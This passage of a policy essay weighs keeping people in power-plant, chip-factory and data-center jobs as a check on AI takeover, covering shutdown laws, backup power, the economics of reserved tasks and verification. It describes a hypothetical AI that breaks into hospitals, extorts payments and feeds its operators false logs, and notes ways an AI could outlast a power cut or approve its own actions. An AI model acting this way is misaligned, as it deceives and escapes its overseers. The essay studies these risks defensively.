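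Their finding concerns what officials could do lawfully. They expect that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an obvious catastrophe. The law matters more in a less certain case, when a utility manager might hesitate to cut off a customer based on a disputed warning. No court has ruled on an order of this kind, so their conclusion is a well-argued but untested reading of the law.

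### Backup power

Even an immediate order to the utility might not stop the AI. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Similarly, in July 2024, a transmission line fault in northern Virginia made dozens of data centers switch to their own power. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid within minutes, and staff later had to reconnect much of it by hand. Backup equipment is meant to keep data centers running through outages, and it would do the same if officials cut the power to shut one down.

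Existing emergency rules can encourage data centers to keep running without grid power. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets the grid operator tell certain large customers to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators during a power shortage. Either response helps the grid, but only reducing demand could slow an AI running in a data center.

Diesel generators eventually need more fuel, which gives officials another way to stop them. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power for two days would use 4,800 megawatt-hours of electricity. At about 70 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour, it would burn 336,000 gallons:

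4,800 × 70 = 336,000

The data center's two-day supply of diesel is about 42 tanker loads, so once it ran out, drivers would have to deliver 21 loads a day to keep the building running. Police could stop the tankers at the gate, or the drivers could refuse to come. A data center that runs on diesel therefore depends on human drivers, at least until trucks can drive themselves and refuel the tanks.

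An AI system could make the stored fuel last longer by using less power. If it needed only a tenth of the building's electricity, two days of fuel might last up to 20 days. A data center with gas turbines and its own pipeline connection would not need tankers, so officials would have to cut off its gas as well.

### When a power cut would help

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut power to a moderately dangerous AI system running on computers they could identify. They imagine a mid-sized company that licenses a model from a developer and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The company runs the model in a colocation data center, where several companies rent space for their computers. The developer has no control over the adapted model or the computers.

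Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates so many accounts that nobody has a full list of them. The company's monitoring shows nothing because the AI has been giving it false logs.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not help here. The company would probably earn far less than $500 million from the AI, so the act would not cover it. The developer might be large enough to receive an order, but it could not shut down computers it did not control. The data center's owner could shut them down, but the act would not apply to an owner that only rented out space.

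A technician inside the building could probably do more than the utility. If the AI was running only on the company's rented machines, the technician could disconnect their power without affecting the other tenants. Cutting grid power wouldn't stop the AI until the backup ran out, and would then affect everyone in the building. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, RAND's Michael Vermeer considers a local shutdown technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks a global shutdown would be almost impossible.

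A useful law might therefore let data center staff disconnect a customer when a named official tells them to, and protect the owner from being sued if the warning turns out to be wrong. It should also require a breaker that disconnects the batteries and generators, as in the proposal for physical shutdown controls at very large data centers. Colgan and colleagues make no such proposal, but they criticize current plans for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and not on how to do it.

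None of these measures would help against an AI system with copies in many countries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. It argues that people have to prepare for the impossible cases by giving an AI system fewer ways to attack. An early enough power cut might keep a costly case from becoming an impossible one.

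### Mostly overrides

Most of these measures do not create a reserved task, because the AI would keep running if people did nothing.

| Measure | What people must do to keep the AI working | What people could do to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Montana's bill as introduced | Nothing | Disable the AI's control and run the facility themselves |
| Montana's law as enacted | Nothing | Whatever the company's policy allows |
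| California's SB 833 | Approve most of its actions | Refuse approval |
| EU AI Act, for infrastructure | Nothing | Use a stop button or similar procedure |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing | Order the company to restrict the AI or shut it down |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Nothing | Press the company's button |

Of these laws and bills, only SB 833 clearly reserves a task for people, but that task is a decision rather than physical work. If approval required only a click on a screen, an AI system that had taken over the computer could give the approval itself. A physical switch would be safer, but too slow for many power grid operations.

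Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that each data-center chip could be built to stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute, a much more frequent version of Buterin's weekly approvals. A computer would have to send messages that often, so this would become a reserved task only if that computer also stopped unless a person regularly did something physical, such as turning a key.

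None of the measures reserves physical work in power plants, chip factories or data centers for people. A company could comply with all of them and still use robots to replace its pumps, service its generators and deliver its fuel. The AI Kill Switch Act would also let a company automate the shutdown, because it requires the company to have the technical ability to stop the AI but doesn't require a person to be there to do it.

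## The economic cost of keeping people in these jobs

If robots learn to swap out worn pumps in a data center, but a rule reserves that job for technicians, the owner will have to keep paying technicians to do it. Their wages are a small cost today. The cost could become much larger once machines can do almost everything else, because the whole economy might then grow only as fast as people can do the reserved work.

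### Wages at a reactor, a chip factory and a data center

American nuclear plants spent nearly $10.5 billion on labor in 2023, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025). They also spent $5.44 billion on capital projects, or $7.06 per megawatt-hour, so they must have generated about 770 million megawatt-hours. Labor therefore cost about $13.60 per megawatt-hour:

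10,500 ÷ 770 ≈ 13.6

A contract with Amazon gives an idea of what that electricity can earn. Talen Energy, which owns most of a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, expects roughly $18 billion over 17 years for supplying up to 1.9 gigawatts. If it delivered the full amount around the clock from the start, the price would be about $64 per megawatt-hour:

18,000,000,000 ÷ (17 × 1,900 × 8,760) ≈ 64

On those figures, labor costs equal about 21% of revenue. Deliveries will build up gradually, so the true price is higher and labor's share is lower. But a plant without a customer like Amazon may earn much less. If it sold electricity at the industry's average generating cost of $31.76, labor costs would equal 43% of revenue.

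The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026) counts 94 reactors in the United States, and Hiatt's *The Nuclear Workforce* puts direct employment at about 52,900. That is some 560 people per reactor, few of whom work the controls. A one-reactor site needs about 19 people to cover the legal minimum of four licensed operators per shift. The U.S. Department of Energy gives a median salary of $122,610 for reactor operators, so the 19 would earn about $2.3 million a year, less than half a percent of the reactor's revenue. Most of the payroll goes to engineers, guards, maintenance workers and other staff.

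TSMC spent NT$396 billion on employees in 2025, or 10.4% of revenue, according to its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*. More than a quarter of that was profit-sharing bonuses, so payroll would shrink if profits fell. The total also includes researchers and head-office staff. Production labor alone cost 6.2% of revenue, and depreciation of production buildings and machines was 2.7 times as much.

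Payroll's share of revenue is harder to estimate for a single factory. Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) reports that TSMC's first Arizona factory employed 3,000 people. Company-wide, TSMC's payroll averages about NT$4.7 million (roughly $150,000) per employee, using the headcount of 83,825 in TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. If the Arizona staff cost the same on average, their payroll was about 21% of the NT$66.8 billion in revenue TSMC reports for its Arizona subsidiary in 2025. That was the factory's first full year of production, so the share will probably fall as output grows.

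Data centers employ very few people for the money invested in them. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes a site with 5 gigawatts of computing capacity and about 1,000 permanent jobs. Figures from JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, imply that jobs supported by data-center operations pay about $80,000 a year each. At that rate, the site's payroll would be around $80 million a year.

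Meta will use the computers itself, so its revenue has to come from a comparison. IREN (2025), a company that rents out AI computers, signed a contract with Microsoft worth $9.7 billion over five years for 200 megawatts. That is $9.7 million per megawatt each year, and at the same price Meta's site would earn $48.5 billion:

80 ÷ 48,500 ≈ 0.0016

Wages would be less than 0.2% of revenue. Several companies told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers. At that ratio, Meta's site of nearly 10 million square feet would need 2,000 workers, and wages would still be about 0.3% of revenue.

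| Site | Staff | Payroll per year | Revenue per year | Payroll as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average American reactor | 560 | $112 million | $520 million | 21% |
| TSMC's Arizona factory | 3,000 | $460 million | $2.2 billion | 21% |
| TSMC as a whole | 83,825 | $12.8 billion | $123 billion | 10% |
| Meta's Louisiana data center | 1,000 | $80 million | $48.5 billion | 0.2% |

These shares probably overstate what a company would save by automating, because robots also cost money. But companies required to employ people also have to recruit them. Staff turnover at American nuclear plants averaged 7.3% a year from 2010 to 2022 but reached about 9% in 2022, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024). At 9%, a reactor with 560 staff has to hire and train about 50 people a year. TSMC expects to need 6,000 workers in Arizona by the end of the decade, twice as many as in 2025.

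### How a few human tasks can limit everything else

Payroll is a poor measure of the cost in a far more automated economy because some tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one is of little use without the other. A robot factory could build a thousand new servers, but they would sit idle if only people are allowed to connect the cooling and nobody has time to do it.

Economists call such tasks weak links, or bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The rest of the shuttle could not make up for the bad seal. The article also cites Stanford economist Charles Jones's remark that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner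 is not 100 million times more productive.

A standard formula shows how a weak link limits output:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the amount of machinery and L is the amount of human work. The number a sets how important machines are, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Machines can replace people completely if r is 1, but production needs both if r is below zero.

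Suppose r is −1 and a is 0.95, so that human work accounts for only 5% of costs at the start. The formula becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.95/K + 0.05/L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is also 1. A hundredfold rise in machinery then gives:

1 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.05) ≈ 16.8

Adding machines keeps shrinking the first term but leaves the 0.05 unchanged, so output can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. If better tools let each person tend ten times as many machines, the 0.05 falls to 0.005 and the ceiling rises to 200.

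| Machinery | Output with today's tools | Output if each person tends ten times as many machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 168 |
| No limit | 20 | 200 |

A rule that requires a person to be present therefore costs much less than one that also bans labor-saving tools. Recruiting ten times as many people for the reserved jobs would raise the ceiling just as much. Hiring that many might be possible if automation had left many people without other work.

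The formula also shows why wages are a poor guide to the future. If workers earn what their work adds to output, their share of income rises from 5% to 84% when machinery grows a hundredfold. Output is then 16.8 times as high, so their hourly pay rises about 280-fold. Most of the extra pay would be a transfer to the workers, not a loss to society, and more people would train for the jobs until pay came down. But the high pay would give every owner a strong reason to get around the rule, and a competitor without such a rule would have a large advantage.

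Everything depends on r, and on how much of the economy the rule covers. The next table gives the ceiling on output with unlimited machinery and the original tools:

| Share of costs in tasks reserved for people | r = −2.33 | r = −1 | r = −0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

The strategy would reserve certain jobs in power, chips and data centers for people. These jobs might make up much less than 5% of the economy. The strategy's designers could limit its economic cost by reserving only a few tasks and letting machines do the rest.

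### How far economists expect bottlenecks to slow growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more detailed version of this formula. They base their preferred setting, which corresponds to the column with the lowest ceilings, on studies of how easily American companies replace workers with equipment. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. The formula predicts this decline when r is below zero, because the cheap, abundant input becomes less valuable.

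With the same setting, they find that unlimited productivity in tasks worth a third of the economy would raise total output by less than a fifth, because physical work would limit the gain. They have in mind the tasks people now do at computers, many of which AI may soon take over.

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is less encouraging for anyone who wants to reserve jobs for people. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did, and most growth came from giving machines more tasks. The estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about how much of each task companies had automated in each decade. Different assumptions about r bring the loss down to 57% or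 push it above 100%. Stopping new automation everywhere is also far more drastic than reserving a few kinds of job.

Their simulations of the future are closer to the strategy, because one version requires people to do 3% of tasks forever. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, this version is indistinguishable from full automation for about 75 years. Other tasks would still not be automated during that time, so reserving the 3% for people would cost almost nothing. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. With full automation, income then becomes infinite before 2060. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result shows that permanently reserving tasks for people could become very expensive within a few decades.

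Some forecasters expect the cost to arrive sooner. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, based on earlier automation than Jones expects. At that rate, a rule that held growth back by two years would leave the economy about 41% smaller than it would otherwise have been, compared with about 5% smaller at 2.5% growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) explains that the two camps disagree mainly about how serious the bottlenecks are.

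Economists also disagree about which tasks will be the bottlenecks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the main limit on growth will be the cost of having people check machines' work. If so, companies will need human inspectors anyway, and a law reserving inspection for people would cost little extra.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) looks at physical work instead. Its title refers partly to the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects. In its model, human labor can remain necessary if computing power is limited and some physical tasks are very costly to automate. If computing power grows without limit, people stay necessary only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. A law requiring people to do an essential task could have the same effect, but only while companies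 obeyed it.

### When robots could build more robots

Reserving jobs for people would cost the most if robots could build factories that made more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar analyze this possibility in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They describe three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, much as Lee and Cotra imagined. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive and companies three times as well organized, and the number of manual workers might double as people leave office jobs. Davidson and Hadshar give no doubling time for this stage because the gain happens only once. The gain could come fairly quickly because it requires no new robots.

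In the second stage, robots replace the workers and can make more robots without them. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think the first doubling in this stage might take about a year. They base this partly on American manufacturing, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as its buildings and equipment. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which they expect better management by AI to shorten. They also calculate that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year could pay for itself in five months, but new factories take longer than that to build. The one-year estimate is loose, and elsewhere in the note they give the first doubling time as "a few years."

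Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In the third stage, very small machines would do the building. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks.

The first stage favors the strategy because people could stay in all the physical jobs while output rose tenfold. They would be a weaker safeguard, though, if they only followed instructions. The cost of keeping them in these jobs would become serious in the second stage.

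Under the earlier formula, a rule that lasts three years has a moderate cost, but one that lasts ten could be enormously expensive. Suppose machinery doubles every year, and output would grow just as fast if machines did everything. After three years, machinery has grown eightfold, and output with some tasks reserved for people has grown almost sixfold. After ten years, machinery has grown about a thousandfold, but output has grown just under 20-fold, which is 98% less than if machines did everything. With the better tools, output grows about 169-fold, and the loss is 84%.

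### Costs and benefits outside the formula

A technician's mistakes might cost a data center more than the technician's wages. On the figures above, Meta's Louisiana site would earn about $5.5 million an hour, so a mistake that shut down the whole site for 15 hours would cost as much in lost revenue as a year's payroll. Robots would make mistakes too, but if they made fewer, that could easily matter more to the owner than saving the wages.

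Some of the work reserved for people is dangerous, such as mining and repairing power lines in storms. If, for illustration, the rule covered 20 million people and their jobs killed 10 in every 100,000 each year, there would be 2,000 deaths a year that robots might have prevented. A sensible rule would therefore probably let machines take over the most dangerous tasks first and reserve safer ones for people, such as authorizing a restart by hand.

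Slower growth could lead to far more deaths. Davidson and Hadshar expect cheap physical labor to help relieve hunger and disease, and to let everyone live as comfortably as the very wealthiest do now. About 60 million people die each year. If full automation would prevent even 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 3 million more deaths. However, much medical progress may not depend on replacing power-plant crews. AI systems could design drugs while people still ran the laboratories and factories. The rule would slow medical progress mainly once buildings, equipment and energy for research ran short.

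People can also keep a system going when storms, software bugs or human attackers disable its automation, as Ukraine's crews did after hackers opened their breakers. A company that keeps a crew as a safeguard against AI therefore gets some protection against ordinary failures, even if no AI system ever attempts a takeover.

But reserved tasks, unlike overrides, also make a system more fragile, since a strike or epidemic can stop it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that weak links may increase the dangers of AI even as they slow its benefits, because damage to one link can harm the whole chain. A reserved task is a weak link kept on purpose, so an attacker would have good reason to target it.

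### Whether the price is worth paying

People who oppose reserved tasks can argue that the costs are real and would fall on people who had no say in them, while the benefit depends on a disaster that may never happen. Employing a technician in Louisiana does not help a family without clean water or medicine. The technician also might not prevent a takeover. If the rule only delayed one, the world would have given up a great deal of wealth for extra time it might not use well.

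Supporters can reply that people could repeal a costly rule later but could not undo a takeover. They can also point out that extra income matters less to people who are already rich. Suppose each doubling of income improves life by the same amount. An economy that grows twentyfold doubles about 4.3 times, while one that grows a thousandfold doubles about ten times. The smaller economy would then provide about 43% of the improvement with 2% of the output.

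That argument makes the permanent ceiling less alarming, but the ceiling would still give up more than half of the possible improvement. A permanent rule would therefore need very strong evidence that it prevented a likely catastrophe. A temporary rule needs less evidence, particularly if it starts before robots can replace most workers and costs little more than wages.

Making the rule cheaper can also make it less useful. If each technician tends ten times as many machines, the economy can grow much larger, but an AI system then has to deceive or coerce only a tenth as many people for each machine it needs. Cotra's worry about a few hundred essential workers applies, since a data center already needs only about one worker for every 5 megawatts. But governments could require some extra staff at little cost. Doubling the staff of Meta's site would cost about $80 million a year, or 0.2% of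 what its computers could earn.

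## Enforcing human roles when firms and states compete

Competition can undo a rule that reserves data-center jobs for people, even if everyone involved would prefer to keep it. A data-center owner might not mind paying technicians if every rival had to do the same, but if one rival switches to robots, the others may lose business to it. Similarly, a country that reserves jobs for people may fear falling behind one that doesn't.

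### Why each side automates

Suppose two rival companies or countries, A and B, each decide whether to keep people in essential jobs or automate those jobs. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for A and then for B.

| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps people, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by keeping people. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by keeping people. Automating is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both automate and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had kept people. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep people doesn't solve it, because each side gains a point by breaking the promise.

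The dilemma begins only when robots can do the work well enough to be worth buying. Until then, both sides keep people in these jobs even if no rule requires it.

### What would change the result

Penalties can deter automation if inspectors check for it. If a side gains 1 point by automating and has a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 4 points to outweigh the gain.

Meta's Louisiana data center would spend about $80 million a year on staff. If replacing those workers with robots saved all of that, and inspectors had a 10% chance of catching the owner each year, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to deter the owner. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty of $20 million a day would take 40 days to reach that amount.

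Nobody can fine the United States or China, so a rival state would have to impose any penalty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. This threat would work poorly for enforcing staffing rules, because satellites can spot a huge new computing site but not robots replacing technicians inside an old one.

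Having few companies to watch also helps. If each has a 95% chance of obeying a rule, the chance that all of them obey it is 90% with two companies but only 36% with 20. A single supplier such as ASML could refuse to design its machines for robots to repair. That would work only while customers had no alternative supplier, and export controls on servicing have already given Chinese factories a reason to look for one.

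A side might also keep people because it thinks automating would endanger itself. But this reason can weaken once its rival automates, because an AI takeover that began in one country would probably harm the other too. Suppose a side gains 1 point by automating, a takeover would make each side lose 3 points, and each side that automates creates a separate 50% chance of a takeover. The first side to automate raises the chance from zero to 50%, so its expected loss is 1.5 points, more than it gains. If its rival has already automated, it raises the chance only from 50% to 75%. Its expected loss from automating is then 0.75 points, less than the 1 point it gains.

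Each side would then keep people in these roles as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and both would automate if that trust broke down. Inspections could then work without penalties, because they would only have to reassure each side that the other was still keeping people.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states in a race would be so careful. They think officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. By contrast, when scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

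### Why skeptics expect the rules to fail

Cotra expects rules and physical bottlenecks to delay automation within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI can do the work. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she explains that the industry is lightly regulated, doesn't sell mainly to consumers, and likes new technology. By the time such AI arrives, the industry will already have automated heavily with earlier systems, so it could add better ones quickly. If a supplier moves too slowly, an AI company can take over that part of the work itself.

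Cotra's argument is strongest for data centers and weakest for nuclear plants, which are among the most regulated businesses in the world. An AI company would also struggle to replace ASML and its suppliers. But regulators are loosening reactor crew rules partly to meet demand from data centers, so the industry may influence even the strictest rules. Cotra calls the length of the delay an open research problem.

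Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up, because each step is a sensible choice for the manager making it. Companies that let AI make decisions outpace those that don't, so the others follow. Business then moves too fast for people to keep up, and companies need more AI to cope. Meanwhile, people lose the skills to take over, and switching the AI off becomes increasingly expensive. The account is plausible, and Montana's legislature weakened its shutdown bill even before any such crisis. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how fast this would happen, and they write mainly about decisions, which are easier to hand to software than repairs are.

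A formula for this kind of reliance comes from Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which borrows its method from evolutionary biology. In their model, people either keep the ability to manage without AI or come to rely on it. Staying independent costs them a fraction *c* of their offspring in normal times. In each human generation there is a chance *p* that AI fails, and then only independent people have offspring. Children inherit their parents' tendency to stay independent. If a share *f* of a group stays independent, the group's long-run growth rate is:

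p log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

Natural selection favors the value of *f* that makes this largest:

f = p ÷ c

If independence puts people at a 30% disadvantage and AI has a 3% chance of failing in each generation, 10% of people stay independent. That may be too few to keep control. Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to penalize misbehaving AI rises in proportion to the share who are independent. In one of their examples, that share must exceed 40% before well-behaved AI systems spread faster than selfish ones. Selection would keep that many people independent only if the chance of failure were above 12%.

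In this model, people underinvest in staying independent of AI because independence benefits them individually only when AI fails, while the power to control AI benefits everyone. Fewer people stay independent as AI becomes more reliable.

The model is a poor guide to timing because its human generations last 25 to 30 years, while a company can drop a training program in a month. A legislature can also require more independence than anyone would choose. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They conclude that institutions may have to preserve independence that individuals would give up, which is a good argument for crew rules.

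Most of their paper is about whether AI's dependence on people would make it treat them well. AI systems that share software can fail together, and people can choose to restore the ones that have helped them, so helping people works as insurance. But if such failures happen in 2% of AI generations and helping takes 10% of an AI system's resources, selection favors helpful behavior at most 20% of the time, and not at all once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can. People also have to work out which systems deserve help, and everyone has a reason to leave that work to others.

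### Trains, ports and cockpits

Rules that keep people in jobs already exist in several industries. American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, with no federal minimum. In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019. A court threw out the withdrawal, and the FRA issued a final rule in 2024. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule in August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, which is the source for this history. The vote was 2–1, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*.

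The rule has many exceptions. Small railroads can use one-person crews for most cargo if they notify the FRA and take certain precautions. The largest railroads must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two, which will get easier as automation improves. Like the new reactor crew rules, this test covers accidents but not whether people could stop a machine that had turned against them.

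The FRA estimated the cost at $6.6 million over ten years. Railroads argued that this estimate left out the largest cost, the wages they could have saved with smaller crews. The majority found no evidence for this, partly because railroads can still apply to use one-person crews. The dissenting judge thought the FRA had not considered cost adequately.

The decision also addresses the lack of accident statistics, a problem that any rule against AI takeover would face. The judges quoted an earlier ruling that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee." However, Congress gave the FRA a broad safety mandate, and no agency has a similar one for data centers.

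Foreign competition puts little pressure on the rule, because foreign-owned railroads must also follow it when they run trains in the United States. Some pressure comes at the border, where Mexican crews may bring trains up to 10 miles into the country. Funk (2026), in *Trump administration pushes tougher English rules for Mexican train crews*, reports that the government wants stricter language and certification standards, partly to keep these crews from threatening American jobs. Competition from trucks is a bigger threat, and a study submitted by the railroads' trade association warned that automation could give trucking companies lower labor costs.

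In ports, a union contract protects human roles. Members of the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, ratified a six-year agreement in February 2025. It keeps the 2018 contract's ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, and it limits semi-automated equipment. According to press reports, employers that add certain semi-automated cranes must hire a worker for each one. The union enforces the contract through arbitration and can strike when it expires in 2030.

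The union had shown its strength with a three-day strike in October 2024 that won a 62% raise over six years. It is unclear how much the automation limits cost. GAO reported in 2024 that all ten of the largest American container ports used some automation, with mixed effects on performance, so employers may be giving up less than they claim. Shippers can send some cargo through Canada or Mexico, but an automated terminal in Shanghai can't take over the work of unloading ships in New York.

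The Federal Aviation Administration has required at least two pilots on airline flights since the 1960s or earlier. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that flying without any pilots could save the industry more than $35 billion a year, and only part of that would come from removing the second pilot. Airbus and other manufacturers have explored having one pilot fly alone for part of a long flight while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union's aviation regulator concluded that nobody could yet show this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

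| | Two-person trains | East Coast ports | Two-pilot cockpits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Federal regulator | Union | National regulators |
| How long it has lasted | Since June 2024 | Since 2018, in two contracts | At least 60 years |
| What it costs | $6.6 million over ten years, which railroads dispute | Unclear | Less than $35 billion a year worldwide |
| Has foreign competition weakened it? | No, and trucks are the greater threat | Little | No, because other countries have similar rules |

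The rules protected only the crew members who remained after earlier cuts. Railroads had already gone from five crew members to two before the FRA acted. Airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, but in 1981 a presidential task force found that two people could safely fly the new jets, and the flight engineer's job disappeared. These cases suggest that regulators can maintain a minimum crew size for a long time but do not stop automation from reducing crews to that minimum.

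All three rules also cover work that has to be done in a particular place. Ocean shipping is different, because a shipowner can register a vessel in another country and hire a cheaper crew. American law requires mostly American crews on American-registered ships, and the number of those ships in foreign trade has fallen from more than 1,000 in the early 1950s to fewer than 100. Crew costs were an important reason for the decline, though not the only one.

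Power plants have to be fairly near their customers because most electricity can't travel far. But a customer in Ohio can use an AI model running in another country without noticing, so a data center owner that dislikes a staffing rule can build elsewhere. Such a rule would probably need to cover every country with a large share of the world's AI chips, or apply to any company that sells AI services in a large market, wherever its computers are. Chip factories fall somewhere between power plants and data centers, because chips are easy to ship but a new factory takes years to build.

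### What the nuclear launch affirmation shows

The United States and China have agreed on one role for humans, which is control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep this control when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024. Their statement is not a treaty, and it doesn't define human control or provide for inspections.

The two leaders could agree because neither was giving up much. Automating the launch decision might save a few minutes, but a mistaken launch would bring retaliation, so each side would want a person in charge even if the other didn't. But fear can also push a state toward automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officials, though, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

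The affirmation is therefore weak evidence that the two countries could agree to keep people in power plants and chip factories. Automating those would save money every day, while the danger would be uncertain and shared. The affirmation also protects only the decision, so a president who saw a false attack warning created by an AI system would still be in control in the sense the two leaders meant.

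### Whether inspectors could check who does the work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a treaty to pause AI development would be ineffective without verification, because each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret and so would continue too. A treaty on staffing would have the same weakness unless inspectors could check compliance.

Inspectors would have to find out whether a site could run without its staff, which is harder than counting the people who work there. They could check staff numbers by watching a gate, comparing payroll records with tax records, or counting cars in satellite photographs. But a power plant could employ 500 people it no longer needed and keep the robots that could replace them in a warehouse nearby.

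The most direct way to test whether a facility still needs people would be to send everyone away and see if it keeps running, but the test would have to last longer than the interval between the tasks people do. If a data center's pumps need a technician every six months, running for a week without one would not show whether it depends on technicians. Stopping a chip factory for the same test could ruin wafers worth many millions of dollars, so owners would fight it.

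Nuclear plants are the best place to start. The NRC already stations inspectors at every American plant, and international inspectors visit reactors in many countries to account for nuclear material. They could check crews and maintenance records on the same visits, though China would have to agree to far more access than it allows now.

Chip factories are harder to inspect because their owners guard their methods closely. A 1987 arms control treaty offers a partial precedent. Under it, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked what came out, without needing to see how the factory worked. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors at a chip factory could likewise check for repair robots at the gate, but these would be harder to identify than missiles, which are large and easy to recognize. Chip factories already contain thousands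 of machines that move wafers without human help, and a software update might turn some of them into repair robots after the inspectors had counted them.

ASML's engineers would notice if a factory stopped using people to service its lithography machines, so they could report violations, except at factories that export controls have made them leave.

### Unions and voters

Human roles have lasted longest where an organized group gains from them. More than 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 public comments on the FRA's train crew rule supported it. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54–11 to add the Railway Safety Act, which would require two-person crews by law, to a large transport bill. The committee then approved the whole bill 62–2 (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that President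 Trump backed the act as he sought union support for Republicans before the midterm elections. According to BLET, a union of train crews that championed the act, Vice President JD Vance sponsored an earlier version as a senator. A law would protect the crews better than the FRA's rule because a future administration could not withdraw it without Congress.

The Association of American Railroads (2026) objected that some of the bill's mandates would raise costs without addressing the causes of accidents, and FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* reports that railroads and other businesses expect the safety measure to cost billions. The railroads still lost the committee vote by a wide margin, which suggests that strong support can overcome an industry's resistance when the jobs are familiar and the danger is easy to picture.

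But unions want jobs and good pay, and neither guarantees that a machine depends on people. A dockworker hired to watch a semi-automated crane satisfies the port contract even if the crane could run without anyone. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman suggests that AI systems should have to get a person's informed approval before any important action. He expects strong pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow things down. But he considers it a greater danger that regulators would protect existing jobs by stopping AI from doing useful work. His example is New York's subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

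Unions are also in a weaker position in the AI industry. Many American utility workers belong to one, but few chip-factory or data-center technicians do. Construction unions often support new data centers because their members build them.

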